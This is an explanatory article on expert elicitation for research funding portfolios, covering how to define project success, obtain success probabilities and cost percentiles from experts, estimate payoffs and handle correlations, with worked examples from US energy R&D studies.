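# Expert elicitation of success probabilities, payoffs and correlations for research portfolios

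## What a research portfolio model asks of experts

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for expressing an expert's uncertainty about a quantity as probabilities. Analysts use it when a decision depends on something nobody can measure yet, such as the price of solar power in 2030. Dividing a research budget is such a decision, because the funder has to commit the money before the projects produce results, and many of the projects have no precedent.

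Most experience with research portfolio models comes from energy. *Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy* (Chan and Diaz Anadon, 2016) put the US Department of Energy's spending on energy research and basic energy science at about $5 billion a year since 2009. A portfolio model is a calculation that helps funders decide how to divide such a sum among batteries, reactors, biofuels and solar cells. It combines estimates for the separate projects into an average value for the whole set and a measure of the spread around that average.

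The model needs three inputs. The success probability, p, is the chance that a project reaches a stated endpoint by a stated date at a stated level of funding. The National Academies' guidance for panels reviewing the Department's programmes likewise ties this probability to the money, technical support and management that a programme will have over its life. The payoff, v, is the value gained if the project succeeds, compared with what would have happened without it. Dependence between two projects means that learning the outcome of one changes the probability of the other's outcome. Two battery projects that rely on the same new material are dependent, because a fatal flaw in the material would make both fail.

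Milford, Henrion and colleagues (2021), in *Energy sector portfolio analysis with uncertainty*, trace this way of thinking to finance, where an investor in shares can estimate average returns and correlations from years of prices. Innovations, they point out, have "little or no past data", so they interviewed experts.

### The mean and variance of a portfolio

Suppose every project either succeeds or fails. Project i pays vᵢ with probability pᵢ and otherwise pays nothing. The mean value of the portfolio is:

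mean = Σ pᵢvᵢ

That is, multiply each payoff by the chance of getting it, then add up the results. The variance measures how far the actual total is likely to land from this mean:

variance = Σ vᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + 2 Σ vᵢvⱼcᵢⱼ

The first sum runs over the projects and the second over the pairs of projects. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome. It is zero when the outcome is certain and largest, at 0.25, when the odds are even. The payoff is squared, so doubling it quadruples the project's term in the first sum. The covariance cᵢⱼ is the chance that both projects succeed minus pᵢpⱼ, the chance that both would succeed if they were independent. It is positive when the projects tend to succeed or fail together. Dividing it by √[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)] gives the correlation, a number between −1 and 1.

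If project A has a 20% chance of paying $100 million and project B has a 50% chance of paying $40 million, each adds $20 million to the portfolio's mean payoff of $40 million. But A adds 100² × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1,600 to the variance, while B adds only 40² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 400. The variance also includes a covariance term, which depends on how often both projects succeed.

| Chance that both succeed | Correlation | Mean ($ million) | Variance | Standard deviation ($ million) | Chance that neither succeeds |
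|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.25 | 40 | 1,600 | 40.0 | 35% |
| 10% (independent) | 0 | 40 | 2,000 | 44.7 | 40% |
| 15% | 0.25 | 40 | 2,400 | 49.0 | 45% |

The mean is the same in every row, so a funder who cares only about the average, and whose payoffs simply add together, can ignore dependence. Dependence matters to a funder who needs at least one success, because the chance of having none rises from 35% to 45% down the table.

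The payoff from two successful projects, though, often differs from the sum of their separate payoffs. Baker, Bosetti and Diaz Anadon, in *Energy Policy Special Issue on Defining Robust Energy R&D Portfolios*, give solar power and storage as possible complements, each worth more if the other succeeds, and nuclear power and carbon capture as possible substitutes. If A and B were substitutes worth $120 million together instead of $140 million, the mean would fall to $38 million under independence and to $37 million in the bottom row, so dependence would matter even to a funder who looks only at averages.

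### How many numbers this takes

For n projects the model needs n success probabilities, n payoffs and n(n − 1)/2 correlations. The correlations soon outnumber everything else: five projects have 10 pairs, ten have 45, and 25 have 300. They also come to dominate the variance. Picture 25 identical projects, each with a 20% chance of paying 1. The mean is 5, and if the projects are independent the standard deviation is 2. Give every pair a correlation of 0.25 and it rises to about 5.3. (Pairs are enough for the variance but not for every question a funder might have. The chance that all 25 fail depends on relations among larger groups as well.)

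Chan and Diaz Anadon's own model covers 25 technologies. They drew on surveys of about 100 experts, who gave three points on the distribution of each technology's cost in 2030 at each of three funding levels. That makes 225 figures, and three more per technology for costs in 2010 bring the total to 300. The model also needed 300 correlations, one for each pair of technologies, but the experts supplied very few of them. Only the vehicles survey included questions from which the researchers could estimate any, because such questions were too tiring to add to an already long exercise. The research group itself proposed the correlation matrix and assumed independence for many of the pairs.

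Experts have to estimate the chances of success separately for each funding level, because funding changes them. The National Research Council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase Two)* (2007) contains a hypothetical example about efficient lighting. With government research, US industry has a 10% chance of reaching 150 lumens per watt, a 50% chance of reaching 100, and a 40% chance of making no advance. Without it, the chances are 0%, 30% and 70%. The expected benefit is $3,136 million with the research and $2,323 million without it. The programme is worth only the difference, $813 million, because the country could expect the rest anyway.

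A funder who is moving money between projects needs to compare how a change in funding would affect each project's expected payoff. The National Research Council warned that a programme's ratio of benefits to costs is the wrong guide for this decision, and that the Department needs to know what a budget increase would add to each programme. Projects A and B above have the same expected payoff, but if another $1 million would raise A's chance of success from 20% to 22% and B's from 50% to 51%, it would add $2 million of expected value in A and $0.4 million in B. Calculating this difference takes more than one success probability per project. Twenty-five projects at three funding levels need 75 probabilities. If the correlations also varied with funding, each of the 300 pairs of projects would have nine combinations of funding levels, or 2,700 correlations in all.

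Milford and colleagues describe a model that the Department commissioned. Interviewers questioned 167 experts on 36 technologies and collected 1,304 quantities, at funding of zero, the planned amount and double that amount. Early versions of the model treated all the uncertainties as independent.

### What kind of numbers they are

The probabilities in such a model are subjective. A research project runs only once, so a figure of 20% expresses an expert's degree of belief, not a frequency observed over many repetitions. One way to measure that belief is to imagine offering the expert two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if the project succeeds, and the second if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she finds the bets equally attractive when 20 of the balls are red, her probability is 20%. Two well-informed experts can give different figures for the same project without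 either having made an arithmetic mistake.

Many research outcomes are matters of degree, and experts usually describe these with percentiles. An expert's 10th percentile for a future cost is the value that she thinks the true cost has a 10% chance of falling below, and her 50th percentile, or median, is the value it has an even chance of falling below. If an engineer puts the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of a battery's cost in 2030 at $80, $120 and $200 per kilowatt-hour, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the cost will be between $80 and $200. If the funder defines success as a cost below $80, she has also given a success probability of 10%. Chan and Diaz Anadon preferred percentiles because engineers are used to thinking in units of cost. Milford and colleagues' experts gave both a "probability of advance", the chance that the research would achieve anything appreciable, and a range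 for the size of the advance if it did.

Whether to trust such numbers depends partly on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, by Verdolini, Diaz Anadón and colleagues, uses the standard definition, in which a judge is calibrated if, over the long run, of all the things to which the judge gives some probability, that proportion turn out to be true. Checking this takes a record of many forecasts, because a single 20% forecast is compatible with both success and failure. Calibration is also not enough by itself. In a field where a fifth of projects succeed, an expert who gives every project 20% is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in choosing among them.

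The usual measure of dependence between quantities such as costs is Spearman's rank correlation. For example, five possible futures could be ranked from cheapest to most expensive, first by the cost of grid batteries and then by the cost of car batteries. If the grid ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the car ranks in the same futures are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the two orders nearly agree. The formula is 1 − 6Σd²/[m(m² − 1)], where d is the difference between the two ranks in each future and m is the number of futures. Here it gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The result ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical orders. The more familiar Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Chan and Diaz Anadon chose ranks on the grounds that people find it easier to think about whether two things rise together than whether they do so in a straight line. The two measures are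 equal for projects that either succeed or fail, so the correlations in the table above are both Spearman and Pearson correlations.

### Why ask experts at all

The obvious alternative to asking experts is to count past successes. If 30 of 200 earlier projects of the same kind reached their endpoint, 15% is a sensible starting figure for the next one. This works where a funder has backed many similar projects and recorded the outcomes. It fails where there are no similar projects, and even a good record reflects the budgets of its time, so it gives little idea of what doubling the money would do. The National Research Council recounts that an earlier review of the Energy Department's programmes found large commercial successes, among them advanced refrigerator compressors, and costly failures. It would be hard to use those results to estimate the chance that a new method of carbon capture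 will work.

Cost trends are a second source. An analyst fits a curve to past costs, against time or the amount produced, and extends it. The method works only if the technology has a history of sales, which carbon capture and new battery chemistries lack, and if the old trend continues. Verdolini and colleagues cite Brazilian sugarcane ethanol, whose costs began to fall much faster after 1985, so a forecast from the earlier data would have been too pessimistic. They add that the uncertainty in such a forecast usually reflects scatter in the past data, which differs from uncertainty about the future.

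Early indicators, such as the performance of a precursor technology, can help when the path from laboratory to product is well established. They mislead when the indicator improves but the outcome the funder wants does not. Some modellers have assumed a relation between funding and outcomes without using any evidence for it. Chan and Diaz Anadon criticise a 2009 model of this type, in which the chance of a low-cost technology was an exponential function of research spending.

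An expert can draw on unpublished and proprietary results, and can answer a question about a budget that no funder has tried. But the method depends on experts having real knowledge, and even then they can be wrong. Solar costs fell far faster than most of the experts in the energy studies expected. The better argument for elicitation may be that funders rely on judgement in any case. Chan and Diaz Anadon report that the Department's estimates of its programmes' benefits often rested on assumptions from anonymous staff in the programme offices, who stood to gain from larger budgets. A formal procedure at least discloses the numbers and the names of the people who supplied them, so that others can dispute them. Elicitation can also make use of the other sources. The surveys behind Chan and Diaz Anadon's model began by giving each expert a summary of current costs and earlier forecasts.

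### Where the method came from

*How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces one origin of expert elicitation to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested how well groups of experts could predict. This work led to the Delphi method, which *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes as a series of questionnaires with controlled feedback of opinion between them. The questionnaires replaced face-to-face discussion, in which the most senior or most talkative person tends to sway the rest. The version in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) had four rounds, and anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half of the group's answers had to defend or reconsider it. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a severe critique also published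 by RAND, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and that nobody had validated it scientifically.

Delphi aimed at a consensus, whereas decision analysts wanted one person's uncertainty in a form they could use in calculations. Some of the first applications, such as a 1972 study of whether to seed hurricanes with silver iodide to weaken them, dealt with extreme events. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) described the practice of the group at Stanford Research Institute, and *Probability Encoding Manual* (Matheson and Stael von Holstein, 1978) was a handbook for a US defence research agency. The energy surveys come mainly from this second tradition. Chan and Diaz Anadon's experts, for example, answered separately to preserve their disagreements.

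The National Research Council applied the approach at the Energy Department at the request of Congress, which wanted quantitative evidence of what applied energy research was worth. In the 2007 study, six expert panels each assessed one programme. Each panel worked with a decision analyst to draw a tree of possible technical and market outcomes and assign probabilities to the branches, once with the Department's support and once without. The Council judged that the method worked, although some panels doubted their own estimates because they lacked good information about the programmes. It recommended that the Department use the method to evaluate all its applied energy programmes every three years.

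The advice covered success probabilities and payoffs much better than dependence. The Council acknowledged that the success or failure of a competing or complementary technology could change a project's value considerably, but its panels did not evaluate a portfolio, and it left the method for doing so to later work. Even in the lighting example, the chance of both an American and a foreign advance is calculated by multiplying their separate chances, which is correct only if the two are independent.

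## Defining success and estimating its value

An engineer who gives a new battery a 10% chance of costing less than $80 per kilowatt-hour in 2030 hasn't fully defined success. The chance is lower for finished packs than for cells, because a pack costs more than the cells inside it. It is also lower for the average product on the market than for the cheapest one, and it depends on whether the $80 is in today's money or 2030's. Two engineers with the same views about batteries could give different probabilities if they interpreted the question differently.

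A success probability has no definite meaning until the analyst fixes the endpoint, date, funding level and background conditions. Anadon, Baker and colleagues (2014), in *Too early to pick winners*, had to deal with all four when they combined energy surveys by the University of Massachusetts (UMass), Harvard and Italy's Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei (FEEM). The UMass experts had judged costs in 2050, while the others had judged costs in 2030. At the researchers' assumed rates of decline, a solar cost in 2050 corresponds to one about 1.8 times as high in 2030. The budgets differed even more. For carbon capture, the highest budget was $108 million a year in the UMass survey and $22.5 billion in the Harvard survey.

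Differing background assumptions also caused problems. The FEEM experts assumed that solar panels produce 12% of their maximum output over a year. Anadon and colleagues applied this figure to all three surveys, although most of the Harvard and UMass experts had much higher ones in mind. Nearly all the cost of solar power is upfront, so electricity that costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour at 12% would cost about 12 cents at 20%.

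Other people's spending is also part of the background. Baker and Keisler (2011), in *Cellulosic biofuels*, asked seven experts (one of them a two-person team) about making fuel from grasses and wood. Most thought that extra money for fermentation would change little, because the large research centres already at work would probably reach the endpoint without it. Government policy is another background condition. *The Effects of Policy Instruments On the Future Costs of Carbon Capture*, a conference paper, specifies it in its scenarios, one of which combines high US research spending from 2015 to 2025 with unchanged carbon policies worldwide.

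### The clarity test

In decision analysis, a question passes the clarity test if an imaginary outsider who knows every fact about the future could say whether the event happened without asking what the analyst meant. Baker and Keisler used a practical version, in which the experts should be able to agree afterwards on whether a technology had reached its endpoint.

"Develop a cheap, long-lasting battery for the electricity grid" fails the test. A version that passes might run:

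> Suppose that the US government spends $50 million a year (in 2026 dollars) on sodium-ion battery research from 2027 to 2034, and that no new US law subsidises these batteries. In any calendar year up to and including 2035, will a single manufacturer sell at least 1,000 megawatt-hours of sodium-ion batteries for grid use at an average price below $50 per kilowatt-hour (in 2026 dollars, before tax)? To count, the batteries must be sold as complete packs, with a guarantee that they will keep 80% of their capacity after 6,000 full charges.

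The question replaces "long-lasting" with a guarantee because nobody can observe in 2035 how a battery sold that year will perform after 6,000 charges. The minimum quantity rules out a handful of packs sold at a loss for publicity. This precision makes the question narrower than the goal, since a battery at $51 counts as a failure, and so does a cheap battery with a different chemistry. The funder should check that she would be pleased with a yes and disappointed with a no.

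Health care guidance gives similar advice. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends asking for quantities experts might observe directly, although it also reports a lack of empirical evidence for almost every choice of method. *Review of SEE guidelines*, a survey of advice on structured expert elicitation, lists the principle that questions should match the way experts express their knowledge. Baker and Keisler did this by letting experts judge fermentation in litres of ethanol per ton of plant matter and heat-based methods in percent efficiency.

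The researchers settled their ten endpoints over a series of conversations, aiming for targets that some experts found challenging and most did not consider impossible. The endpoints were defined mainly by processing cost, efficiency and the smallest plant size at which the cost should hold. Experts still interpreted some endpoints differently. The efficiency target for turning plant matter into sugar covered only hemicellulose, one component of the plant matter. One expert thought this made the endpoint fairly easy to reach without new funding, while most others thought it unlikely at the low budget. In gasification, which turns plant matter into a gas, one expert argued that a very large plant could meet the target and that the difficulty was meeting it in a smaller one.

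Another weakness of the endpoints was that they used costs "given widespread production", which nobody will observe if the industry never grows. Someone would then have to estimate them, so a stricter question could name an engineering firm in advance and use its estimate. Forecasts that depend on funding are also hard to check. When experts answer for three budgets, the government adopts at most one, so at least two-thirds of the answers can't be checked against events.

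Some funders define success with an existing scale, the Technology Readiness Level, which runs from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a system proven in use. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, analysed past energy innovation projects to estimate the chance of reaching level 7 or higher, roughly a prototype that works in its real setting. The amount of funding had no statistically significant effect once the analysis controlled for a project's maturity, expected progress and timing. Funding may still matter, because funders may give larger sums to harder projects, and the expected progress may already reflect the budget. Readiness levels don't measure cost, so a technology at level 9 can still be too expensive for anyone to buy.

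### Fixed endpoints and percentiles

The UMass group fixed an endpoint and asked experts for the probability of reaching it at each budget. Baker, Chon and Keisler used this design for solar cells in *Advanced solar R&D* (2009) and for carbon capture in *Carbon capture and storage* (2009). Anadon and colleagues report that the solar endpoints consisted of a manufacturing cost per square metre, an efficiency and a lifetime, and that the budgets were $25 million and $140 million a year. The carbon capture experts judged technical and cost endpoints at three budgets, from about $13 million to $108 million a year.

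One route in the biofuels study heats plant matter to make an oil, then refines the oil. Its average estimated success probability rose from 30% with $200 million of research funding to 75% with $2.5 billion. For the routes that begin by making sugar, individual experts' estimates ranged from 0% to 70% at low funding and from 40% to 88% at high funding.

Harvard and FEEM instead fixed the probabilities and asked experts for the corresponding costs. For each budget, the experts gave the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of a technology's future cost. For example, Bosetti, Catenacci and colleagues (2012) questioned sixteen European experts for FEEM in *The Future Prospect of PV and CSP Solar Technologies*.

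Both designs produce points on the same curve, which gives the chance that the cost falls below each possible value. For the engineer's battery, a UMass interviewer would have named the $80 cost and asked for the chance of falling below it, 10%, while a Harvard or FEEM interviewer would have named the 10% chance and asked for the cost. The difference matters when the funder needs a part of the curve that nobody asked about, because the analyst then has to fill it in.

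Anadon and colleagues set the lowest possible cost so that its ratio to the 10th percentile equals the ratio of the 10th percentile to the median. With a 10th percentile of $80 and a median of $120, the lowest possible cost is 80 × 80/120, or about $53. Under this rule, the battery has no chance of costing $50, even though nobody asked the engineer about that price. A funder hoping for a breakthrough at $50 should ask about it directly.

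A single fixed endpoint gives no information about near misses or about results much better than the target. Baker and Keisler accepted it as a coarse approximation because asking each expert for a joint distribution over cost, efficiency and everything else would have taken far more work. Fixed endpoints seem best suited to research that either works or doesn't, and percentiles to research that makes gradual improvements. Fixed endpoints also make it easier to combine several steps.

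### Breaking success into stages

Suppose that a new liquid for capturing carbon dioxide has to work in the laboratory, then in a pilot plant, and then at a commercial power station below a target cost. An expert gives the laboratory stage an 80% chance. Assuming that it succeeds, she gives the pilot plant 70%, and assuming that both succeed, she gives the commercial stage 50%. The overall success probability is:

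0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28

In general, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). Splitting the question into stages lets people answer only for the stages they know. It also shows where progress would help most. Raising the probability of success at the commercial stage by ten percentage points would increase the total from 28% to 33.6%, while the same gain at the laboratory stage would increase it only to 31.5%.

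The multiplication is valid only if the expert judges each stage assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. If the interviewer just asks how likely the pilot plant is to work, the expert may allow for the chance that the laboratory stage fails, and answer 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. For the commercial stage she then gives 0.28, which is already the probability that all three stages succeed. Multiplying 0.8 × 0.56 × 0.28 gives 0.13, less than half the right figure, because it counts the chance of laboratory failure three times and the chance of pilot failure twice.

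A subtler mistake is to judge the later stages by how they look today, rather than as if the earlier ones had succeeded. Success in the laboratory would be evidence that the chemistry works, so it would probably raise the chance of success in the pilot plant. But the expert should assume only that the earlier stage met its endpoint. Baker and Keisler told their experts to judge the refining of bio-oil as if an oil that met the earlier endpoint existed. An expert who pictured a better oil would have overstated the chance of refining it.

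Dividing a project into many stages can also lower the estimated probability of success. Ten stages at 90% each give an overall probability of 35%, and an expert who is reluctant to go above 90% for any stage will get a similarly low figure for almost any project divided this way.

Leaving out alternative routes makes success look less likely than it is. In the biofuels study, sugar from plant matter could become either diesel or ethanol. Suppose the sugar step has a 50% chance of success and, given cheap sugar, diesel has a 60% chance and ethanol an independent 80% chance. The diesel route alone has a 30% chance of success, but the chance of getting at least one fuel is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 46%. Treating the two routes as fully independent would give 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%, which is too high because both routes fail if the sugar step does.

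Routes that nobody has listed are harder to handle. Researchers who worked on the sugar step gave it better odds at high funding than the other experts did. They saw many possible solutions, one of which would probably work, while the others saw no clear path. Baker and Keisler could not tell which group was right. Specialists may be too hopeful about their own field, but people also tend to underestimate the combined chance of many separate possibilities. An interviewer can at least add "by any other method" to the list when the funder cares about the goal rather than a particular project.

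### From technical success to value

A project can reach its endpoint and still be worth nothing. Suppose a new kind of power plant produces electricity at $100 per megawatt-hour and existing plants produce it at $70. Research that lowers the new plant's cost to $80 saves nothing, because nobody has a reason to switch. Research that lowers it to $60 saves $10 per megawatt-hour, or $1 billion a year if the new plants supply 100 million megawatt-hours annually. If the two results are equally likely, the expected saving is $500 million a year. An analyst who used only the average cost of $70 would estimate a saving of zero, because that is the same as the cost of existing plants.

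An energy-economy model extends this comparison to the whole energy system. The analyst enters a set of technology costs, and the model calculates what companies and households would buy, how fuel prices would respond, and what would happen to spending and emissions. She runs it with and without the research success, and the difference is the payoff. To include uncertainty, she repeats the exercise for many sets of costs drawn at random from the experts' distributions. Chan and Diaz Anadon used one such model, MARKAL, to compare research budgets.

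Such a model can include effects that no technology expert would think of. Milford and colleagues give the example of efficient electric heat pumps. If many households installed them, demand for natural gas could fall, and so could its price. Cheaper gas would make gas-fired power stations more competitive, which might reduce the value of research on wind and solar power.

Baker, Chon and Keisler put their experts' answers on solar power and carbon capture into MiniCAM, a model that links the economy, energy use and the climate, to estimate how much each technical success would reduce the cost of cutting emissions. For carbon capture, they concluded that uncertainty about the potential for storing carbon dioxide mattered more than cost differences between the capture methods. A funder who asked only about capture would have missed the larger uncertainty in the payoff.

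The result also depends on the analyst's choice of model, so *Low carbon energy RD portfolios that are robust when models and experts disagree* (2022) combines several expert surveys with several models. It cites work by Gillingham and colleagues, who found that most results varied more with uncertain inputs, such as population and the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, than with the choice of model.

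For a first estimate, simple arithmetic may be enough. Baker and Keisler calculated the cost of a gallon of fuel as:

C = f/E + Pv

Here f is the cost of plant matter containing as much energy as a gallon of gasoline, E is the share of that energy that reaches the fuel, P is the processing cost per gallon, and v adjusts for the fuel's energy content. With switchgrass at $70 a ton, f is about 51 cents. If E is 40%, the plant matter for each gallon costs $1.27, and at 70% it would cost 72 cents.

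Their most ambitious endpoint was a cost of $2.27 a gallon, and they assumed a cost of $3.80 if the research failed. Success would save $1.53 a gallon, so with a 75% probability of success the expected saving is about $1.15. Raising the assumed cost of failure to $5 left the choice of projects essentially the same, but at $2.80 there would have been no reason to fund the more expensive routes.

Turning a saving per gallon into a national benefit adds more uncertainty. Baker and Keisler estimated that a saving of $1 a gallon would be worth $20 billion a year if biofuels supplied a fifth of US transport fuel. They converted 14.65 million barrels a day into 287 million gallons, apparently counting only the gasoline that a barrel of crude oil yields. If those are barrels of finished fuel, at 42 gallons each, the total is 615 million gallons a day and the benefit is about $45 billion a year. An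 error of this size in the payoff changes the expected value about as much as doubling the success probability.

### Who should judge the value

A battery chemist knows a lot about electrodes but has no special knowledge of gas prices in 2040, the success of rival technologies or the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, raises the question of which topics have experts who can make informed judgements. Even if the chemist knew the facts, it would not be her job to decide how much a cleaner river is worth compared with a lower electricity bill. Asking her for the total value also risks counting the chance of failure twice, because she may already have lowered her estimate to allow for it.

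Baker and Keisler asked only about technical breakthroughs, not how widely people would adopt them, partly because an earlier review had found that experts tend to underestimate the difficulty of adoption. Specialists can still help with particular inputs to the payoff. For instance, a grid operator may know how quickly utilities replace old equipment.

Some research, such as basic science, much of public health, and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), has no market price. Success in alignment might mean preventing a disaster. For such work, a funder can draw up a value tree. She divides the overall aim into criteria, scores each project's success on every criterion, and adds up the weighted scores.

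Pairwise comparison is one way to find the weights. Suppose the trustees of a foundation that funds infectious disease research consider lives saved twice as important as help for the poorest countries, and help for the poorest countries three times as important as new knowledge. To be consistent, they must also consider lives saved six times as important as new knowledge, which gives weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. If they say four times instead of six, the analyst asks them to reconsider. A vaccine that scores 100, 20 and 0 on the three criteria totals 66, and a study of how viruses spread from animals that scores 40, 60 and 100 totals 52.

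The analytic hierarchy process is built on such comparisons. Milford and colleagues warn that methods like this, which mix qualitative judgements with numbers, are more open to bias and overconfidence. The weights also have to refer to actual amounts, because "twice as important" means little until the trustees know whether 100 points stands for a thousand lives or a million.

Zero on the payoff scale has to mean no success, because the portfolio model multiplies each payoff by a probability. If two projects would be worth 50 and 100 compared with nothing, but the trustees give the first one 0 because it is the worst on their list, its expected payoff is zero even if it is certain to succeed.

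### When payoffs overlap

Two projects can be technically unrelated and still compete to solve the same problem. If either success would be enough, the second one adds little. This is an overlap in payoffs, and it differs from a correlation between successes. Take two projects that each have a 50% chance of success and would each be worth $100 million alone. Their average combined payoff, in millions of dollars, is:

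| Relation between successes | Payoffs add up | One success is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 75 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 100 | 62.5 |

The overlap reduces the average by $25 million even when the successes are independent. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it by another $12.5 million, because the backup project is then more likely to fail when the first does.

Overlap can also change which projects a funder should choose. Suppose a third project, independent of the others, has a 30% chance of solving a different problem worth $100 million. Either of the first two projects combined with the third has an expected payoff of $80 million, whereas the first two together have an expected payoff of $75 million if they are independent. Ranking the three by their individual expected payoffs of $50 million, $50 million and $30 million would instead select the first two.

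The biofuel endpoints overlap in this way. Ethanol at Baker and Keisler's endpoint would cost $2.79 for the energy in a gallon of gasoline, a saving of $1.01 compared with failure. With a 40% success probability, the ethanol research has an expected saving of 40 cents a gallon by itself. But if the $2.27 route has a 75% chance of succeeding independently, ethanol is the cheapest fuel only in the remaining 25% of cases, and its research adds about 10 cents. (It could be worth more than that if the cheaper route could not supply the whole market.)

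With many projects, no expert could list all the overlaps. Twenty-five projects can succeed or fail in more than 33 million combinations, each of which might have its own payoff. An economic model can instead calculate the payoff for each combination that comes up in a simulation.

The analyst has to avoid counting competition between technologies twice. In the model that Milford and colleagues describe, a success in wind research leads to more turbines and fewer gas and solar plants, so a solar success becomes worth less even if the technical outcomes are independent. An expert thinking of this competition might report a negative correlation between wind and solar, and the model would then count the competition in both the correlation and the payoffs. To prevent this, the interviewer can ask only about technical outcomes, for example whether news of a cheaper turbine would make the expert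 think a cheaper solar cell more likely.

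## Obtaining probabilities and ranges from an expert

Once the funder has a question that passes the clarity test, someone has to obtain the battery engineer's estimates of $80, $120 and $200. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles (2018), in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, divide this work among three roles. An analyst prepares the questions and processes the answers, a facilitator runs the session, and the experts give their judgements but are not responsible for the decision. The experts may know little about probability, so the facilitator has to help them with it.

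### Choosing the experts

The most eminent expert available may not give the most accurate estimates. For *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and starfish density, and later compared the answers with measurements. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and the most accurate people were not among those whom colleagues had recommended. Colleagues recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts, although the women who took part were slightly more accurate than the men and much better calibrated.

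Since nobody can reliably pick the best expert in advance, analysts ask several. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, say the usual advice is to ask four to ten. Practitioners cited in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* wanted at least six and saw little benefit beyond 12. Grigore, Peters and colleagues, in *Methods to elicit probability distributions from experts*, found that panels in health studies ranged from three to 23 experts, with a median of five. A panel of 20 or 30 makes sense mainly when the questions cover several specialities.

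A pollster would find these numbers absurdly small. But a pollster wants to know what a population thinks, while the funder wants to know what a battery will cost, and the average opinion of every battery engineer alive could still be wrong. Engineers read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes, which averaging cannot remove. If each expert's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error of n experts is:

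σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the correlation between experts' errors, ρ, is 0.3, using six experts instead of one cuts the variance by 58%. Using twelve cuts it by 64%, and using 58 cuts it by only 69%. Six experts with more varied backgrounds, for whom ρ is 0.1, cut it by 75%. So it is better to seek people from different laboratories, companies and disciplines before adding more people. The reef study fits this pattern, since the average of all 58 people who finished was no better than that of a typical group of five to nine.

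### The session in order

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) allows two weeks to four months for preparation. It calls for at least two subject specialists, preferably from outside the panel, to check the draft questions for ambiguity.

Guidelines disagree about when to send background material. *Review of SEE guidelines* lists six that recommend supplying it during preparation. Hemming and colleagues' guide recommends holding it back until the experts have given a first answer, because people tend to stay close to any number they have just seen. If the experts read that batteries cost $150 today, the whole panel's estimates may drift towards $150. But an expert who has forgotten a recent result will give a worse first answer without the material.

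The session starts with training. The facilitator explains what a percentile is, warns the engineer that most people give ranges that are too narrow, and has her practise on something like next week's weather. Eleven of the 14 health studies that Grigore and colleagues reviewed trained their experts. O'Hagan's *SHELF* offers an online course that experts can take beforehand. Hanea and colleagues note that the advice on training comes from practice, and that nobody has rigorously measured how much training improves judgements.

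Next, the facilitator reads out the question with all its conditions and asks for the extremes before the middle. What is the lowest plausible cost of a battery pack in 2030? He says "plausible" to discourage her from answering zero. If she says $70, he asks her to imagine that it is 2030 and packs do cost $70, and to explain how that happened. He then does the same for the highest cost. The engineer has now thought about two quite different futures before giving a best guess. People who start with a best guess tend to set a range only a little above and below it.

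The analyst only then asks the expert for the median, followed by the 10th and 90th percentiles. He can check the last two by asking whether she would rather win a prize if the cost falls outside her range of $80 to $200 or if she draws a red ball from an urn in which two of the ten balls are red. If she prefers the first bet, her range is too narrow.

The facilitator also asks for her reasons and writes them down. They may show that she was thinking of cells instead of packs, and the funder can examine them if another expert disagrees. Finally, he shows her answers back to her as a graph and in words: "You are saying there is one chance in ten that packs will cost more than $200." She may then change the probability if she thinks it is too high or too low.

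Elicitation is tiring, so Hemming and colleagues recommend asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. A project with three funding levels takes three questions, so a day is enough for five or six such projects.

### Percentiles or fixed values

The interviewer can obtain the engineer's percentiles by bisection, a series of questions that require only fifty-fifty judgments. The engineer first names a value that the actual cost is equally likely to fall above or below. She then divides the range on each side into two equally likely parts, which gives the quartiles.

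The roulette method, also called the histogram method, is a common aid when the values are fixed. The interviewer draws columns for ranges of cost and gives the expert 20 chips, each worth 5%. If she puts two chips on $40–80, eight on $80–120, five on $120–160, three on $160–200 and two on $200–240, she has given the same 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles as before. She can see the shape of her distribution and change it by moving chips. But the interviewer chooses the columns, and the expert may take them as a hint about which costs are reasonable.

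Of the 14 health studies, four used the histogram method and three used bisection. Five of the guidelines in *Review of SEE guidelines* recommend asking for percentiles. Six allow fixed values, but none recommends them. Hanea and colleagues also prefer percentiles for quantities such as costs, partly because some researchers consider questions about quantities easier than questions about probabilities. They know of no experiment designed solely to compare the formats, so asking for percentiles is only a reasonable default.

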